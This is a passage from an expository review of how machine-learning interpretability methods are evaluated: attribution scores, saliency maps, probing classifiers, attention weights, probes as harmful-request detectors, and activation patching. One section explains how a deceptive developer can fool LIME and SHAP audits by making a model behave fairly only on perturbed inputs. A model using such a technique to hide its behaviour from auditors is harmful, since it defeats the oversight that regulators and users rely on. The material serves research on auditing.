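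Correlated inputs cause another problem when the bank retrains its model. The new model might use the employer's confirmation instead and be exactly as accurate. *The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a computer-checked proof that no ranking of features can be faithful, stable and complete under such conditions. A ranking that follows what each model uses will change with retraining, while one that stays the same will be wrong about one of the models unless it leaves the two inputs unranked. The proof assumes only Breiman's Rashomon effect.

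### Hiding discrimination from LIME and SHAP

A dishonest developer can exploit the fact that LIME and SHAP run a model on unnatural inputs. Slack, Hilgard and colleagues (2019), in *Fooling LIME and SHAP*, imagined a company that wants to use a discriminatory model and knows that regulators will check it with these methods. Using data on Florida defendants, they built a model that predicted high risk for every African American defendant and low risk for everyone else. They then trained a random forest to tell real records from the altered ones that LIME or SHAP generates. The full system used race when a record looked real and a harmless feature when it looked altered.

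They repeated this with data on crime in American communities, where the sensitive feature was the percentage of residents who were white, and on German loan applicants, where it was gender. The table shows the share of test cases in which the attack moved the top score away from the sensitive feature.

| Data | LIME | SHAP |
|---|---|---|
| Florida defendants | 100% | 84% |
| Crime in communities | 100% | 100% |
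| German loans | 91% | 85% |

The systems built to fool LIME made the same decisions as the discriminatory model on every held-out record. Those built to fool SHAP matched it on only 75% to 91% of records, so hiding the discrimination from SHAP changed some of the decisions. SHAP was also harder to fool when the system used two harmless features, because its scores must add up to a fixed total for each prediction and so tend to spread over several features.

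In this attack, LIME matched the model on artificial records but failed on real ones, the reverse of the surrogate in the loan example. The attack requires a developer who intends to deceive, so it does not show how often LIME misdescribes models built without that intent. *SHLIME* (2025) proposes a defence against the attack.

### Asking people to predict the model

An explanation is supposed to help a person, so some researchers tested whether people who had seen an explanation could predict the model's outputs. They call this simulatability. Doshi-Velez and Kim (2017) described two such tests in *Towards A Rigorous Science of Interpretable Machine Learning*. In forward simulation, a person gets an input and an explanation and predicts the model's output. In counterfactual simulation, the person is asked what change to the input would produce a different output.

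Doshi-Velez and Kim complained that researchers mostly judged interpretability by "you'll know it when you see it". They wanted shared collections of test problems, like those for classification but with human participants. This would extend the common task method to explanations. They thought the best test was to have experts such as doctors use explanations in their real work, and offered simulation, in which people try to predict a model's output, as a cheaper substitute. They also argued that people need explanations precisely when they cannot fully write down what they want from a system, as with fairness or safety.

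In *The Mythos of Model Interpretability*, Lipton (2016) complained that the task of interpretation "appears underspecified". Papers gave different and sometimes unrelated reasons for wanting interpretable models, and many declared a model interpretable without further argument. Researchers can measure simulatability, but measuring it does not settle Lipton's question of what the explanation is for. Someone could predict a bank's decisions on ordinary applicants perfectly while wrongly believing that the bank checks with employers.

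Hase and Bansal (2020), in *Evaluating Explainable AI*, ran the most careful early tests of whether explanations help people predict a model's output. They recruited 32 students who had taken a course in computer science or statistics. Some predicted how a neural network would classify movie reviews, and others predicted whether a network would put someone's income above $50,000. The students first made predictions without explanations, then saw explanations and predicted the same cases again. In the forward test, the explanations were for different cases, so they could not reveal the answers. Hase and Bansal also chose cases so that the network was wrong half the time, so guessing the true answer did not help.

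Besides LIME, they tested Anchor, which gives a rule under which the model usually makes the same prediction; prototypes, which show a similar training example; decision boundaries, which show edits that would reverse the prediction; and a combination of all four methods. The table shows the change in the students' accuracy, in percentage points, from starting averages of 62.7% for reviews and 70.7% for incomes.

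| Method | Movie reviews | Incomes |
|---|---|---|
| LIME | +1.0 | +11.3 |
| Anchor | +1.7 | +5.0 |
| Prototypes | +3.7 | +1.7 |
| Decision boundaries | −1.9 | +5.3 |
| Combination | +3.8 | +0.3 |

Only LIME's gain on incomes was statistically significant. When Hase and Bansal regrouped the same responses by type of test, prototypes also had a significant gain of 9.5 points in counterfactual simulation. They made 20 comparisons in all, so about one would be expected to reach significance by chance. The margins of error were roughly 9 to 13 points, too wide to rule out useful effects for the other methods.

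The students also rated how well each explanation showed why the network "thought what it did", but they showed no sign of predicting its output more accurately after explanations they rated highly. For reviews, a rating of 5 instead of 4 was associated with a change in accuracy of between −2.9 and +5.2 points. Asking people to rate an explanation is therefore a poor substitute for testing whether it helps them predict the network's output. *Explain, Edit, and Understand* (2021) reviews other such studies, including one in which visual attributions did not help people predict how a model would answer questions about images.

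In their counterfactual test, Hase and Bansal edited the inputs and asked for the network's new output, which is closer to an intervention than ordinary held-out testing is. The same test on the bank's model would have exposed the wrong surrogate if it had included an applicant with an unconfirmed job.

### Saliency maps and random weights

For image networks, researchers often display attributions as a saliency map, which highlights the pixels that matter most. The simplest kind shows the gradient, or how much the network's output changes for a tiny change in each pixel. Gradient maps look noisy, so researchers invented variations. Guided backpropagation discards negative values while computing the gradient, and its maps show crisp outlines of objects. Integrated Gradients adds up gradients along a path from a blank image to the photograph and multiplies the result by the difference between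 the two images.

Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018), in *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, suspected that researchers were choosing methods by how good the maps looked. They tested whether the maps depended on what the network had learned. In one test, they replaced the network's learned weights with random ones, layer by layer from the output down, and compared the maps before and after. In the other, they compared maps from a properly trained network with maps from one trained on shuffled labels, which could only memorise the training images. They used a large network trained on ImageNet and smaller ones trained on pictures of digits and clothes. They measured similarity in several ways, including rank correlation, which checks whether two maps put the pixels in the same order of importance.

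Randomising a network's weights substantially changed its gradient maps and its maps from GradCAM, a method that uses the network's last convolutional layer. Maps from guided backpropagation hardly changed, even when every weight was random. They also looked much like the output of an edge detector, a classic image-processing tool that uses no trained model. A user could easily take such a map as evidence that a network had recognised a bird by its outline.

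The result for Integrated Gradients depended on the measure. Its maps still looked like the bird in the original image after several rounds of randomisation, because the method multiplies by that image. But randomisation scrambled the signs of the scores, and the rank correlation fell to about zero almost at once when Adebayo and colleagues took the signs into account.

Yona and Greenfeld (2021) disputed these conclusions in *Revisiting Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, where they argued that the choice of images had confounded the comparison. A picture from the digits dataset contains only the digit, so even a random network's map may highlight it. They built tasks in which the correct map was known and should differ from a random network's. In one, they put two photographs side by side, such as an espresso and a baboon, and trained a network to name only the object from the espresso's group.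 Guided backpropagation passed this test because it highlighted the espresso for the trained network and both objects for the random one.

Binder, Weber and colleagues (2022), in *Shortcomings of Top-Down Randomization-Based Sanity Checks*, raised two further problems with these checks. First, a method that outputs pure noise does very well, because two noisy maps never resemble each other. Second, randomising only the upper layers leaves the lower ones intact, so if the lower layers don't respond to the surface of a lake, a faithful map should give that area low scores both before and after. Binder and colleagues also tried an occlusion test, which blurs parts of an image and checks whether the model's output changes most where the map's scores are highest. Guided backpropagation clearly beat gradients on this test, whereas the sanity checks had ranked gradients higher. *Investigating sanity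 checks for saliency maps with image and text classification* (2021) reports that the results of sanity checks also depend on how researchers randomise the weights.

These critics don't dispute that an explanation of a network should depend on the network. If a method's map stays the same when the correct map should have changed, that is strong evidence against the method, but passing the checks proves little. The checks have still become routine. For example, *Disentangling Visual Transformers* (2025) applies the weight test to the maps of a new image model.

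### What the impossibility theorem rules out

SHAP and Integrated Gradients are both complete, meaning that their scores add up to the difference between the prediction and a baseline, such as the average prediction. Both are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its features, each feature's score depends only on that feature's function. In *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution*, Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues (2022) proved that these two properties, which researchers had treated as a reason to trust the methods, can make the scores useless for common purposes.

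Attribution scores that satisfy completeness don't necessarily show how a prediction would change if a feature changed. Suppose a model predicts the chance of loan approval from income alone, and gives an applicant 60% when the average applicant gets 50%. Completeness requires the scores to add up to that difference, so income, the only feature, scores +10 points. But the model's prediction could be either rising or falling with income at this applicant's level. If it is falling, the applicant would be wrong to read the positive score as a sign that more income would help. A score of zero doesn't show the effect of a change in income either, since it means only that the prediction equals the average.

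The theorem extends this to any number of features. Suppose a user has to decide from the scores whether raising a feature would raise or lower the output. The user's lowest chance of being right across models where the output would rise, and their lowest chance across models where it would fall, add up to at most 1, which is no better than tossing a coin. The same limit applies to deciding whether a model ignores a feature, such as a watermark on an X-ray. It holds for any complete and linear method, as long as the model could be any of a rich enough class. Neural networks of moderate size form such a class, because their outputs can vary far from the applicant to produce any score without changing the model's behaviour near the applicant.

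The theorem covers the worst case, and trained networks might behave better. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained ten networks on each of several datasets and compared the attribution scores with the effects of changing the features. SHAP and Integrated Gradients did little better than guessing. Gradients and LIME could outperform them on tabular data, but every method was close to guessing on images.

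The theorem does not cover linear models, for which most attribution methods give correct answers, or gradients, which reliably show the effect of a small enough change. It limits only what users can infer from the scores alone. They can always change the feature, run the model again and look at the output. Bilodeau and colleagues recommend doing this many times once the user has defined the task.

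Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from near-zero Shapley values that certain eligibility criteria had no effect on patients' survival in the trial. That inference is invalid in general, although the criteria may in fact have had no effect.

### Attribution methods in 2025 and 2026

Attribution methods remain in wide use. According to *Trustworthy Machine Learning through the Lens of Combinatorial Optimization* (2026), a large part of the literature still builds on Shapley values, despite their known problems with correlated features. Shapley values also take a lot of computation, since an exact calculation covers every subset of the features, and 30 features have about a billion subsets. *Applied Explainability for Large Language Models* (2026) describes Integrated Gradients as widely used on language models, and SHAP as computationally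 demanding on long texts.

Researchers disagree about whether Shapley values make sense for language models. *Visualizing token importance for black-box language models* (2025) finds no well-founded theory for applying them to open-ended text. Language models also choose their words partly at random, so the same prompt can produce different answers. Naudot, Sundqvist and Kampik (2025), in *llmSHAP*, show that this randomness breaks some of the Shapley guarantees, depending on the implementation. *Shapley in Context* (2026), by contrast, judges one version reliable for explaining language models' predictions on financial text, because its scores satisfy conditions drawn from knowledge of finance. But SHAP's original conditions did not prevent the failures that Bilodeau and colleagues found, so users of the new version should also check its scores by changing the text.

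Other researchers want to change what counts as an attribution result. In *Rethinking Explainable Machine Learning as Applied Statistics*, Bordt, Raidl and von Luxburg (2024) compare an attribution to a summary statistic such as an average, since it condenses a complicated function into a few numbers. They argue that the inventors of an attribution method should say which human question those numbers answer, and they find that research papers barely discuss this.

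*The Dead Salmons of AI Interpretability* (2025) keeps Lundberg and Lee's idea that an explanation is a model, but proposes that researchers state in advance which causal questions the explanation should answer, then score it on its answers. For the bank's model, one question would be what happens when an applicant claims a job that no employer confirms, which the surrogate with perfect fidelity would get wrong.

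## Probing classifiers and decodable information as evidence

Attribution methods score a network's inputs, while probing examines what the network computes between input and answer. Researchers record the network's activations, the numbers an internal layer produces for a given input. They then train a probe, a small classifier that tries to predict a property such as verb tense from those activations. When probes became popular for studying language models in the late 2010s, researchers mostly judged them like any other classifier, by accuracy on held-out data.

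### How a probe works

Ravichander, Belinkov and Hovy (2020), in *Probing the Probing Paradigm*, describe a typical study. Alexis Conneau and colleagues had trained networks on natural language inference, in which a network reads two sentences and decides whether the second follows from the first, contradicts it or does neither. They then looked for verb tense inside the networks:

1. Collect sentences labelled with the property, in this case past or present tense.
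2. Freeze the trained network so that its weights no longer change, and run the sentences through it.
3. Record the activations for each sentence.
4. Train a separate classifier to predict the label from the activations alone.
5. Report the classifier's accuracy on held-out sentences.

If the probe gets 82% right where guessing would get 50%, researchers usually conclude that the network encodes tense. But the score measures how well the probe, a separate model, predicts tense.

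Joshi and colleagues define a probe's estimand as decodability, an association between the activations and the property being probed. If a probe can predict from one layer's activations whether a language model will refuse a request, then refusal is decodable from that layer. This does not show that the layer computes the refusal, because an earlier layer may encode something that affects both the activations and the refusal.

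High accuracy is also ambiguous because the activations usually encode which word the network is processing. A flexible probe may therefore learn to predict the property from the word, as a classifier trained on raw text would.

### Control tasks and selectivity

Hewitt and Liang (2019), in *Designing and Interpreting Probes with Control Tasks*, measured how much a probe can learn by itself. They studied part-of-speech tagging, which assigns each word one of 45 tags, such as singular noun. They also built a control task by giving every word in the vocabulary a random tag. If "ran" happened to get the tag for an adjective, it kept that tag in every sentence. A language model can't have learned these tags, so a probe can predict them only by identifying each word and memorising its tag. They then defined

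selectivity = accuracy on the real task − accuracy on the control task

They trained probes on about 40,000 sentences, using activations from the first layer of ELMo, a 2018 language model. Some probes were linear, which means they scored each tag by a weighted sum of the activations. The others were neural networks with one hidden layer.

| Probe | Real tags | Random tags | Selectivity |
|---|---|---|---|
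| Linear | 97.2% | 71.2% | 26.0 |
| Neural network, 1,000 hidden units | 97.3% | 92.8% | 4.5 |
| Neural network, 10 hidden units | 97.2% | 80.6% | 16.6 |

Choosing a probe by accuracy would favour the largest one, which did almost as well on meaningless tags as on real ones. Dropout, aTypical protection against overfitting that randomly switches off units during training, did not help and lowered the largest probe's selectivity to 4.1. Researchers use such methods to narrow the gap between training and test accuracy, but a probe that memorises words can also do well on held-out sentences, because they contain most of the same words.

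Selectivity also changed how ELMo's first two layers compared. Linear probes were slightly more accurate on the first layer than on the second (97.2% against 96.6%), as earlier studies had found, but selectivity was higher on the second (31.4 against 26.0). Hewitt and Liang suggest that word identity is easier to read from the first layer, which would help a probe there even if the second layer represented parts of speech better. They leave open which layer represents them better. Guillaume Alain and Yoshua Bengio had compared probes to thermometers, but Hewitt and Liang preferred to compare them to craftspeople, whose results depend on their skill as well as their materials.

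### Effort or information

Voita and Titov (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length*, kept the control tasks but replaced accuracy with description length. They imagine that Alice and Bob both have the activations, but only Alice has the labels, which she wants to send to Bob in as few bits as possible. If a shared probe gives the correct label a probability p, sending that label takes −log₂ p bits, which is 1 bit when p is 0.5 and about 0.15 bits when p is 0.9. Without a probe, sending one of the 45 tags takes about 5.5 bits.

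Bob doesn't have a trained probe at the start, so Alice sends the first 0.1% of the labels uncompressed, and both train the same probe on them. She uses that probe to compress the next batch, they retrain on everything sent so far, and they repeat this until Bob has all the labels. The total number of bits sent is the description length, which is shorter when a probe can learn the pattern from a few examples than when it has to memorise the labels.

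Voita and Titov used a large neural-network probe on ELMo. ELMo's layer 0 contains vectors for individual words, computed before the model uses the rest of the sentence.

| ELMo layer | Accuracy, real tags | Accuracy, random tags | Thousands of bits, real tags | Thousands of bits, random tags |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 93.7% | 96.3% | 173 | 302 |
| 1 | 97.5% | 91.9% | 96 | 515 |
| 2 | 97.3% | 89.4% | 115 | 717 |

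At layer 0 the probe was more accurate on the random tags than on the real ones, but describing the random tags took far more bits. Voita and Titov tried ten probe designs on this layer, and accuracy was higher on the random tags in eight of them, but the description length was shorter for the real tags in all ten. In another experiment they replaced ELMo's weights above layer 0 with random ones. Accuracy on parts of speech at layer 1 fell only from 97.8% to 95.7%, but the description length rose by about half, from 192,000 bits to 294,000.

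Description length still measures prediction, but it also reflects how quickly the probe learns. Voita and Titov relate it to the learning curves that many early machine learning papers included.

Pimentel, Valvoda and colleagues (2020), in *Information-Theoretic Probing for Linguistic Structure*, argued for the opposite approach, which is to use the best-performing probe available, however complex. They define the goal of probing as estimating the mutual information between the tags T and the activations R:

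I(T; R) = H(T) − H(T | R)

H(T) is the uncertainty about a word's tag before anyone looks at the activations, and H(T | R) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. A probe's average loss in bits on new data can't be lower than H(T | R), so subtracting that loss from H(T) gives a lower bound on the mutual information. A better probe gives a tighter bound. Hewitt and Liang asked whether an accurate probe shows that the activations encode linguistic structure or only that the probe has learned the task. Pimentel and colleagues call this "a false dichotomy", because in their framework the two are the same. *A Latent-Variable Model for Intrinsic Probing* (2022) accepts the same rule for estimating information and notes that the resulting score is "the standard evaluation metric for language modeling".

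Pimentel and colleagues prove that a network's activations contain exactly as much information about the tags as the sentence does, provided that every word in every sentence gets different activations. They can't contain more because the network computes them from the sentence. The true mutual information is therefore the same for an excellent language model as for the raw text. It would also be the same for an encrypted copy of the text, since someone with the key could recover every word. Pimentel and colleagues conclude that probing for linguistic properties may not be well grounded at all, and that researchers need a formal definition of how easy information is to extract.

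The dispute is mostly about what probes should measure. Researchers who want the mutual information between a representation and a property should use the best probe, but they already know that the representation can't contain more information about the property than the network's input does. Most researchers want to know what the network has done to make the property easier to read, so it makes sense to limit the probe or measure how much effort it needs. Neither approach shows whether the network uses the property.

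### Properties a network doesn't need

Ravichander and colleagues tested whether a probe would find a property that was useless for the network's task. From a large natural language inference dataset, they kept only pairs in which both sentences were in the past tense, leaving about 70,000 for training. A network trained on these pairs could not use tense to choose an answer, because tense never varied. They trained comparison networks on the same number of ordinary pairs, then probed both kinds of network for tense.

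The probes predicted tense about equally well on both groups of networks. For one design, accuracy was 82.8% on the networks whose task did not require tense and 82.9% on the comparison networks. Guessing would have scored 50%. The results were similar when the probes predicted whether a sentence's subject or object was singular or plural.

Much of this information came from the networks' initial word vectors, which other researchers had trained on a large body of text. When Ravichander and colleagues started from random vectors instead, accuracy on tense for the same design fell to about 63%, but it still barely depended on whether the training data made tense useless. In both cases, a researcher would have been wrong to credit the inference task with teaching the network about tense.

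They also built an artificial task in which a network had to decide whether two strings of the letters a and b began with the same letter. They inserted a c at a random position in half of the strings, which did not affect the answer. A probe could still detect the c with accuracy well above chance. Networks with smaller internal layers retained less information about the c.

These experiments show that a probe can be equally accurate whether or not the network has a use for the property, so researchers need another kind of evidence to find out whether it does. The experiments don't show that ordinary networks ignore tense.

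### Removing a property to see what changes

In *Amnesic Probing*, Elazar, Ravfogel and colleagues (2020) tested whether a network uses a property by removing that property from its activations, letting the network finish its computation, and measuring how much worse it performed. They studied BERT, a language model Google released in 2018, at the last layer before it predicts a word.

To remove a property, they trained a linear probe to predict it and then deleted the directions in the activations that the probe relied on. They repeated this on what was left until no linear probe could beat always guessing the most common label.

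Deleting any directions from BERT's activations might lower its accuracy, so the researchers also deleted the same number of random directions for comparison. As a second check, they gave BERT the correct labels for the removed property and retrained its final stage. If accuracy recovered, losing the property could explain the drop.

In the main experiment, BERT's input included the word it had to predict, and its predictions were 94% accurate before any removal. Dependency labels describe a word's grammatical role, such as subject of a verb.

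| Property | Most common label | Probe accuracy | BERT after removal | BERT after random removal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 11.4% | 76.0% | 7.1% | 12.3% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 13.2% | 89.5% | 12.3% | 56.5% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 31.8% | 92.3% | 61.9% | 89.7% |
| Named entity | 86.1% | 93.5% | 83.1% | 92.6% |
| Start of a phrase | 59.3% | 85.1% | 94.2% | 93.8% |
| End of a phrase | 58.5% | 83.1% | 94.3% | 93.9% |

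Probes identified the starts of phrases far more accurately than guessing would, but removing that information did not reduce BERT's accuracy at predicting words. Elazar and colleagues suggest that BERT may use phrase boundaries at an earlier layer. When they masked the words, as in BERT's training, removing information about the ends of phrases lowered accuracy by 1.5 percentage points, compared with 0.4 for removing random information, so information about phrase ends may have been slightly useful in that setting.

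They also report that probe accuracy had almost no correlation with a property's importance to BERT. Because they tested only six properties, this is weak evidence that no correlation exists. But the phrase-boundary result alone shows that high probe accuracy doesn't guarantee that the model uses a property.

The comparison with random removal shows a problem in the first row. Removing dependency labels meant deleting 738 directions from a 768-dimensional BERT activation. Deleting that many would ruin almost any prediction, and removing random directions did nearly as much damage.

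*Improving Causal Interventions in Amnesic Probing with Mean Projection or LEACE* (Dobrzeniecka, Fokkens and Sommerauer, 2025) repeated the experiment for three of the properties and compared the original removal method with gentler ones. Mean projection deletes a single direction for each label, found by comparing the average activations of words with and without the label. The table shows BERT's accuracy after each removal.

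| Property | Original method | Random, same number of directions | Mean projection | Random, same number of directions |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Dependency label | 8.7% | 4.7% | 79.5% | 94.0% |
| Part of speech, 45 tags | 14.6% | 4.9% | 65.4% | 93.9% |
| Part of speech, 12 tags | 73.0% | 90.2% | 86.9% | 94.1% |

In this rerun, the original method failed its own check for two of the three properties because random removal did more damage than targeted removal. Mean projection passed for all three, as did LEACE, which provably removes all the information about a property that a linear probe could use. Results from the newer methods strengthen the conclusion that BERT uses grammatical information, but suggest that the effect is much smaller. Removing dependency labels reduced accuracy by about 85 percentage points with the original method, 15 with mean projection and 7 with LEACE. An intervention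 can give a badly wrong estimate if it changes more than the researcher intended.

*LEACE* (2023) reports a related mismatch in BERT. Erasing part-of-speech information from one layer at a time had a mild effect on word prediction until layer 8 and the greatest effect at layer 11. Linear probes for parts of speech do best at earlier layers, so a researcher who used probe accuracy to find where BERT relies on this information would have picked the wrong layers.

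### The dispute over attention weights

Researchers had a similar argument about attention weights, which they can read from a network without training a probe. The text classifiers they argued about use an attention mechanism to give each word a weight, then base the prediction on a weighted average of the words' activations. Many papers displayed the weights as a heat map and presented the heavily weighted words as the reasons for the prediction.

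In *Attention is not Explanation*, Jain and Wallace (2019) proposed two tests of whether attention weights explain a model's prediction. If they do, the weights should agree with other measures of a word's importance, and very different weights should lead to a different prediction. They mainly studied recurrent networks, which process a text word by word and carry information forward.

The weights largely failed both tests. On film reviews, their rank correlation with gradients averaged 0.37, and their correlation with the effect of deleting each word was about 0.3. In a simpler model that processed each word separately, the correlation with gradients was about 0.65. A likely reason for the difference is that a recurrent network's activation at one word also contains information about neighbouring words, so a high weight at that position isn't necessarily a high weight on that word.

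For the second test, Jain and Wallace froze the rest of the network and searched for attention weights as different as possible from the original ones that changed the output by no more than 0.01. They often succeeded. For one negative review, the original weights emphasised "waste" and the new ones emphasised "was", but both gave a 1% probability that the review was positive. One exception was hospital notes that the network had classified as showing diabetes. In these notes, a few words clearly indicated the diagnosis, and moving attention away from them changed the prediction.

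Wiegreffe and Pinter (2019), in *Attention is not not Explanation*, objected that a network computes its attention weights with parameters trained jointly with the rest of the network. Jain and Wallace had replaced the weights by hand, separately for each text, without showing that any trained network would produce the replacements. Wiegreffe and Pinter also argued that a second explanation doesn't make the first one false.

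Wiegreffe and Pinter first checked whether the classifiers needed attention. On two news datasets, giving every word an equal weight hardly changed performance, so those datasets could not show whether attention explains a classifier's predictions. On four others, they trained whole networks to match the original's predictions while attending to different words. The networks did so, though their attention weights usually differed less from the originals than Jain and Wallace's did.

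Wiegreffe and Pinter then gave fixed attention weights to a simple model that processed each word without its context, and measured how well it classified texts. They used the F1 score, which accounts for both missed cases and false alarms and is 1 for a perfect classifier.

| Source of the weights | Film reviews | Diabetes |
|---|---|---|
| Equal weights | 0.863 | 0.404 |
| Learned by the simple model | 0.888 | 0.699 |
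| Original network | 0.905 | 0.753 |
| Network trained to attend elsewhere | 0.700 | 0.503 |

They concluded that the original weights captured something meaningful about the words. That is fair, but the test measures whether the weights help another model predict the label. As with a probe, good results show that the weights contain useful information, but not whether the original network made its prediction because of the heavily weighted words. Jain and Wallace did intervene on the network, but they forced it into states it might never reach on its own, which is also a weakness of LIME and SHAP.

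Wiegreffe and Pinter accept that the alternative weights should worry anyone who wants the one faithful account of how a network links inputs to outputs, but they think attention can still provide a plausible rationale, which researchers would have to test on people. *Revisiting Attention Weights as Explanations from an Information Theoretic Perspective* (2022) reports failed attempts to train such alternative networks for question answering and natural language inference, so the problem may be worse for simple classification. Lee, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rigorous Interpretation Is a Form of Evaluation*, repeat an earlier criticism that attention heat maps often help researchers form intuitions without giving them a falsifiable claim.

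### Probes as detectors

Researchers now also use probes on language models as detectors, for example to flag harmful requests. These detectors need to be accurate, but it doesn't matter whether the model itself uses the information that the probe reads. Held-out accuracy is therefore the right kind of evidence, as long as the test data resemble the requests the detector will face.

Probes for truthfulness show how that condition can fail. Azaria and Mitchell trained probes in 2023 to tell true statements from false ones, but Levinstein and Herrmann later found that such probes failed on simple changes such as negation, according to *Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (2026). A probe might correctly classify "Paris is in France" as true but misclassify "Paris is not in France". Marks and Tegmark suggested that these probes may have detected other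 features that correlated with truth in the training data. *Probing and Steering* therefore prioritises a probe's performance on new kinds of data over its performance on data like its training set.

Even good transfer can be hard to interpret. *The Linear Centroids Hypothesis* (2026) trained probes to distinguish text to which Llama-3.1-8B assigned high probability from text to which it assigned low probability, then tested them on true and false statements. Probes transferred better when they used centroids, vectors meant to capture how part of the network transforms its input, than when they used ordinary activations. The paper treats this as confirmation that centroids capture the model's act of producing a truthful statement. But the probes were trained to recognise likely text, so they may have done well partly because true statements also tend to be likely.

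Tsatsos (2026), in *Linear Probes Transfer from Base to Distilled Language Models despite Rotation*, tested whether a probe trained on one model still works on its successors, which would let a company replace its model without retraining its detector. He trained probes to detect harmful requests on four base models of 7 to 32 billion parameters. Base models are the versions that developers later tune for uses such as chat. He then applied each probe unchanged to two successors of its model, one tuned for chat and one trained to imitate the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. He concludes that the probes can be reused in both cases, at least within these model families.

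He also compared the probes with a classifier that saw only the text of the request, to test whether reading activations improved detection. The probes' AUC was 0.15 to 0.20 higher on XSTest, a set of prompts whose safe examples deliberately contain alarming words, and 0.03 to 0.20 higher on prompts from another test, OR-Bench. The probes also flagged 29% to 42% of the prompts that sounded harmful but were benign, so they were partly detecting the appearance of harm.

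How much this matters depends on what users ask. Suppose a service receives 10,000 requests, of which 50 are harmful and 500 only sound harmful. A probe that caught all 50, flagged 35% of the 500 and made no other mistakes would raise 225 alarms, 175 of them false. If more of the service's users were novelists or security engineers, the same probe would raise more false alarms. An operator could estimate the number of false alarms by testing the probe on a sample of the service's traffic.

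A probe that passes such a test is a good detector, but it may not help change what the model does. Some researchers try to steer a model by shifting its activations along the direction a probe found. Joshi and colleagues point to cases where a linear probe was highly accurate but steering along the same direction did not reliably change the model's behaviour.

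## Causal experiments inside language models

Probe accuracy can't show whether a network uses the information in its activations, so some researchers change the activations and see how the output changes. Mechanistic interpretability researchers have relied heavily on such experiments since about 2020, and some of the field's founders explicitly looked for an alternative to benchmark scores. Their work is a hard test of the idea that machine learning's prediction norms shaped interpretability research.

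### Studying a network like an organism

In *Zoom In*, Olah, Cammarata and colleagues (2020), then at OpenAI, observed that interpretability researchers had no shared way to evaluate their work. Those with a background in deep learning often wanted an "interpretability benchmark", while those who studied how people use computers preferred user studies. Olah and his colleagues thought existing evaluations tended to measure whether a method was useful rather than whether it led to true statements. They proposed a third standard, taken from natural science, in which researchers would study a network much as biologists study an organism and make claims about it that experiments could prove false.

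Researchers studied neurons in InceptionV1, an image network trained on ImageNet, that seemed to detect curves at particular angles. Images generated to activate these neurons as strongly as possible contained curves. When the researchers rotated a photograph, one neuron's response faded and the neuron for the next angle responded more strongly. The weights feeding into a curve neuron were positive along the shape of the curve. Finally, the researchers wrote a set of weights by hand, based on their understanding of the algorithm, and the resulting neurons behaved much like the originals.

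Prediction still mattered in this approach, as Olah and colleagues argued that anyone who understands a circuit should be able to predict what editing its weights will do. This is a prediction about an intervention, which is one level above held-out accuracy on Pearl's ladder of causation. However, a circuit of a few connected neurons explains only a small part of a whole network's behaviour. Olah and colleagues also acknowledged that their evidence for similar circuits in different networks was anecdotal.

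*Mechanistic?* (Saphra and Wiegreffe, 2024) describes how this programme became a movement. Olah coined the term "mechanistic interpretability" to distinguish the study of circuits from saliency maps, which then dominated interpretability research on images. In 2021 the group, now at Anthropic, turned to language models, which language-processing researchers had been analysing since about 2016. Those researchers had already argued about probes, attention weights and whether correlations were enough. Many of the newcomers had no background in language processing or even machine learning. They often joined because they thought AI might threaten humanity's existence and that understanding it would reduce the danger. Until mid-2023 they mostly shared results on forums such as LessWrong, and the language-processing researchers complained that the newcomers were reinventing their tools.

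Saphra and Wiegreffe find four meanings of "mechanistic interpretability" in use. The strictest requires causal evidence about a network's intermediate steps, and a looser one covers any study of a network's internals. Some people use the term for any work by the newcomers, and others use it for all interpretability research. Saphra and Wiegreffe add that research under this label rarely refers to causality.

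Koch and Peterson blamed the dominance of benchmarks on researchers' need to publish record scores. Researchers who posted on forums faced less of that pressure. If they also came to depend on scores, career incentives are unlikely to be the only reason.

### How activation patching works

*Causal Mediation Analysis for Interpreting Neural NLP* (Vig, Gehrmann and colleagues, 2020) takes its basic experiment from the theory of causation. Mediation analysis measures how much of a cause's effect passes through an intermediate step. In an example from Pearl, a drug for a disease causes headaches, and the aspirin patients take for the headaches also affects the disease. The drug therefore has a direct effect on the disease and an indirect effect through the aspirin. Vig and colleagues treated parts of a language model as intermediate steps, like the aspirin in Pearl's example.

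They mainly studied GPT-2, a family of language models that OpenAI released in 2019. GPT-2 is a transformer, which processes text in a series of layers. Each layer contains attention heads, which move information between words, and an MLP, a small network that processes each word's activations separately.

Given the prompt "The nurse said that", the model assigned a probability of 22.4% to "she" and 3.1% to "he" as the next word, a ratio of 0.14 in favour of "he". For "The man said that", the probabilities were 2.4% and 31.5%, a ratio of 13.1. Vig and colleagues measured three effects:

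- **Total effect:** replace "nurse" with "man" and let the whole computation change. Here the effect is 13.1 / 0.14 − 1, or about 93.
- **Indirect effect:** keep "nurse", but set one neuron to the value it takes for "man".
- **Direct effect:** use "man", but hold that neuron at the value it takes for "nurse".

Researchers now call the second experiment activation patching. They copy an activation from one run of a model into another and see how the output changes.

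GPT-2 small has 144 attention heads. On a set of sentences with ambiguous pronouns, patching ten heads had as much effect as patching all 144. Vig and colleagues also repeated the experiments on a network with random weights. For sentences about professions, the random network's total effect was 0.12, compared with 112 for the trained one. On one of two pronoun datasets, however, the random network's effect was 0.05, half the trained network's 0.10.

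An activation patch measures the effect of the difference between two sentences. Replacing "nurse" with "man" in the second sentence changes the implied gender but also removes the profession, so a neuron that responds to professions could affect the result. Researchers therefore have to choose the second sentence as carefully as a medical researcher chooses a control group.

### Where a model stores a fact

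Meng, Bau and colleagues (2022), in *Locating and Editing Factual Associations in GPT*, used patching to look for the place where a model stores its facts. Their method, causal tracing, involves running the model three times:

1. In the clean run, the model reads "The Space Needle is in downtown" and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save every activation.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the model's representation of "The Space Needle", so it usually gets the answer wrong.
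3. In the restored run, they add the same noise but put back one saved activation.

The indirect effect of an activation is the probability of "Seattle" in the third run minus its probability in the second.

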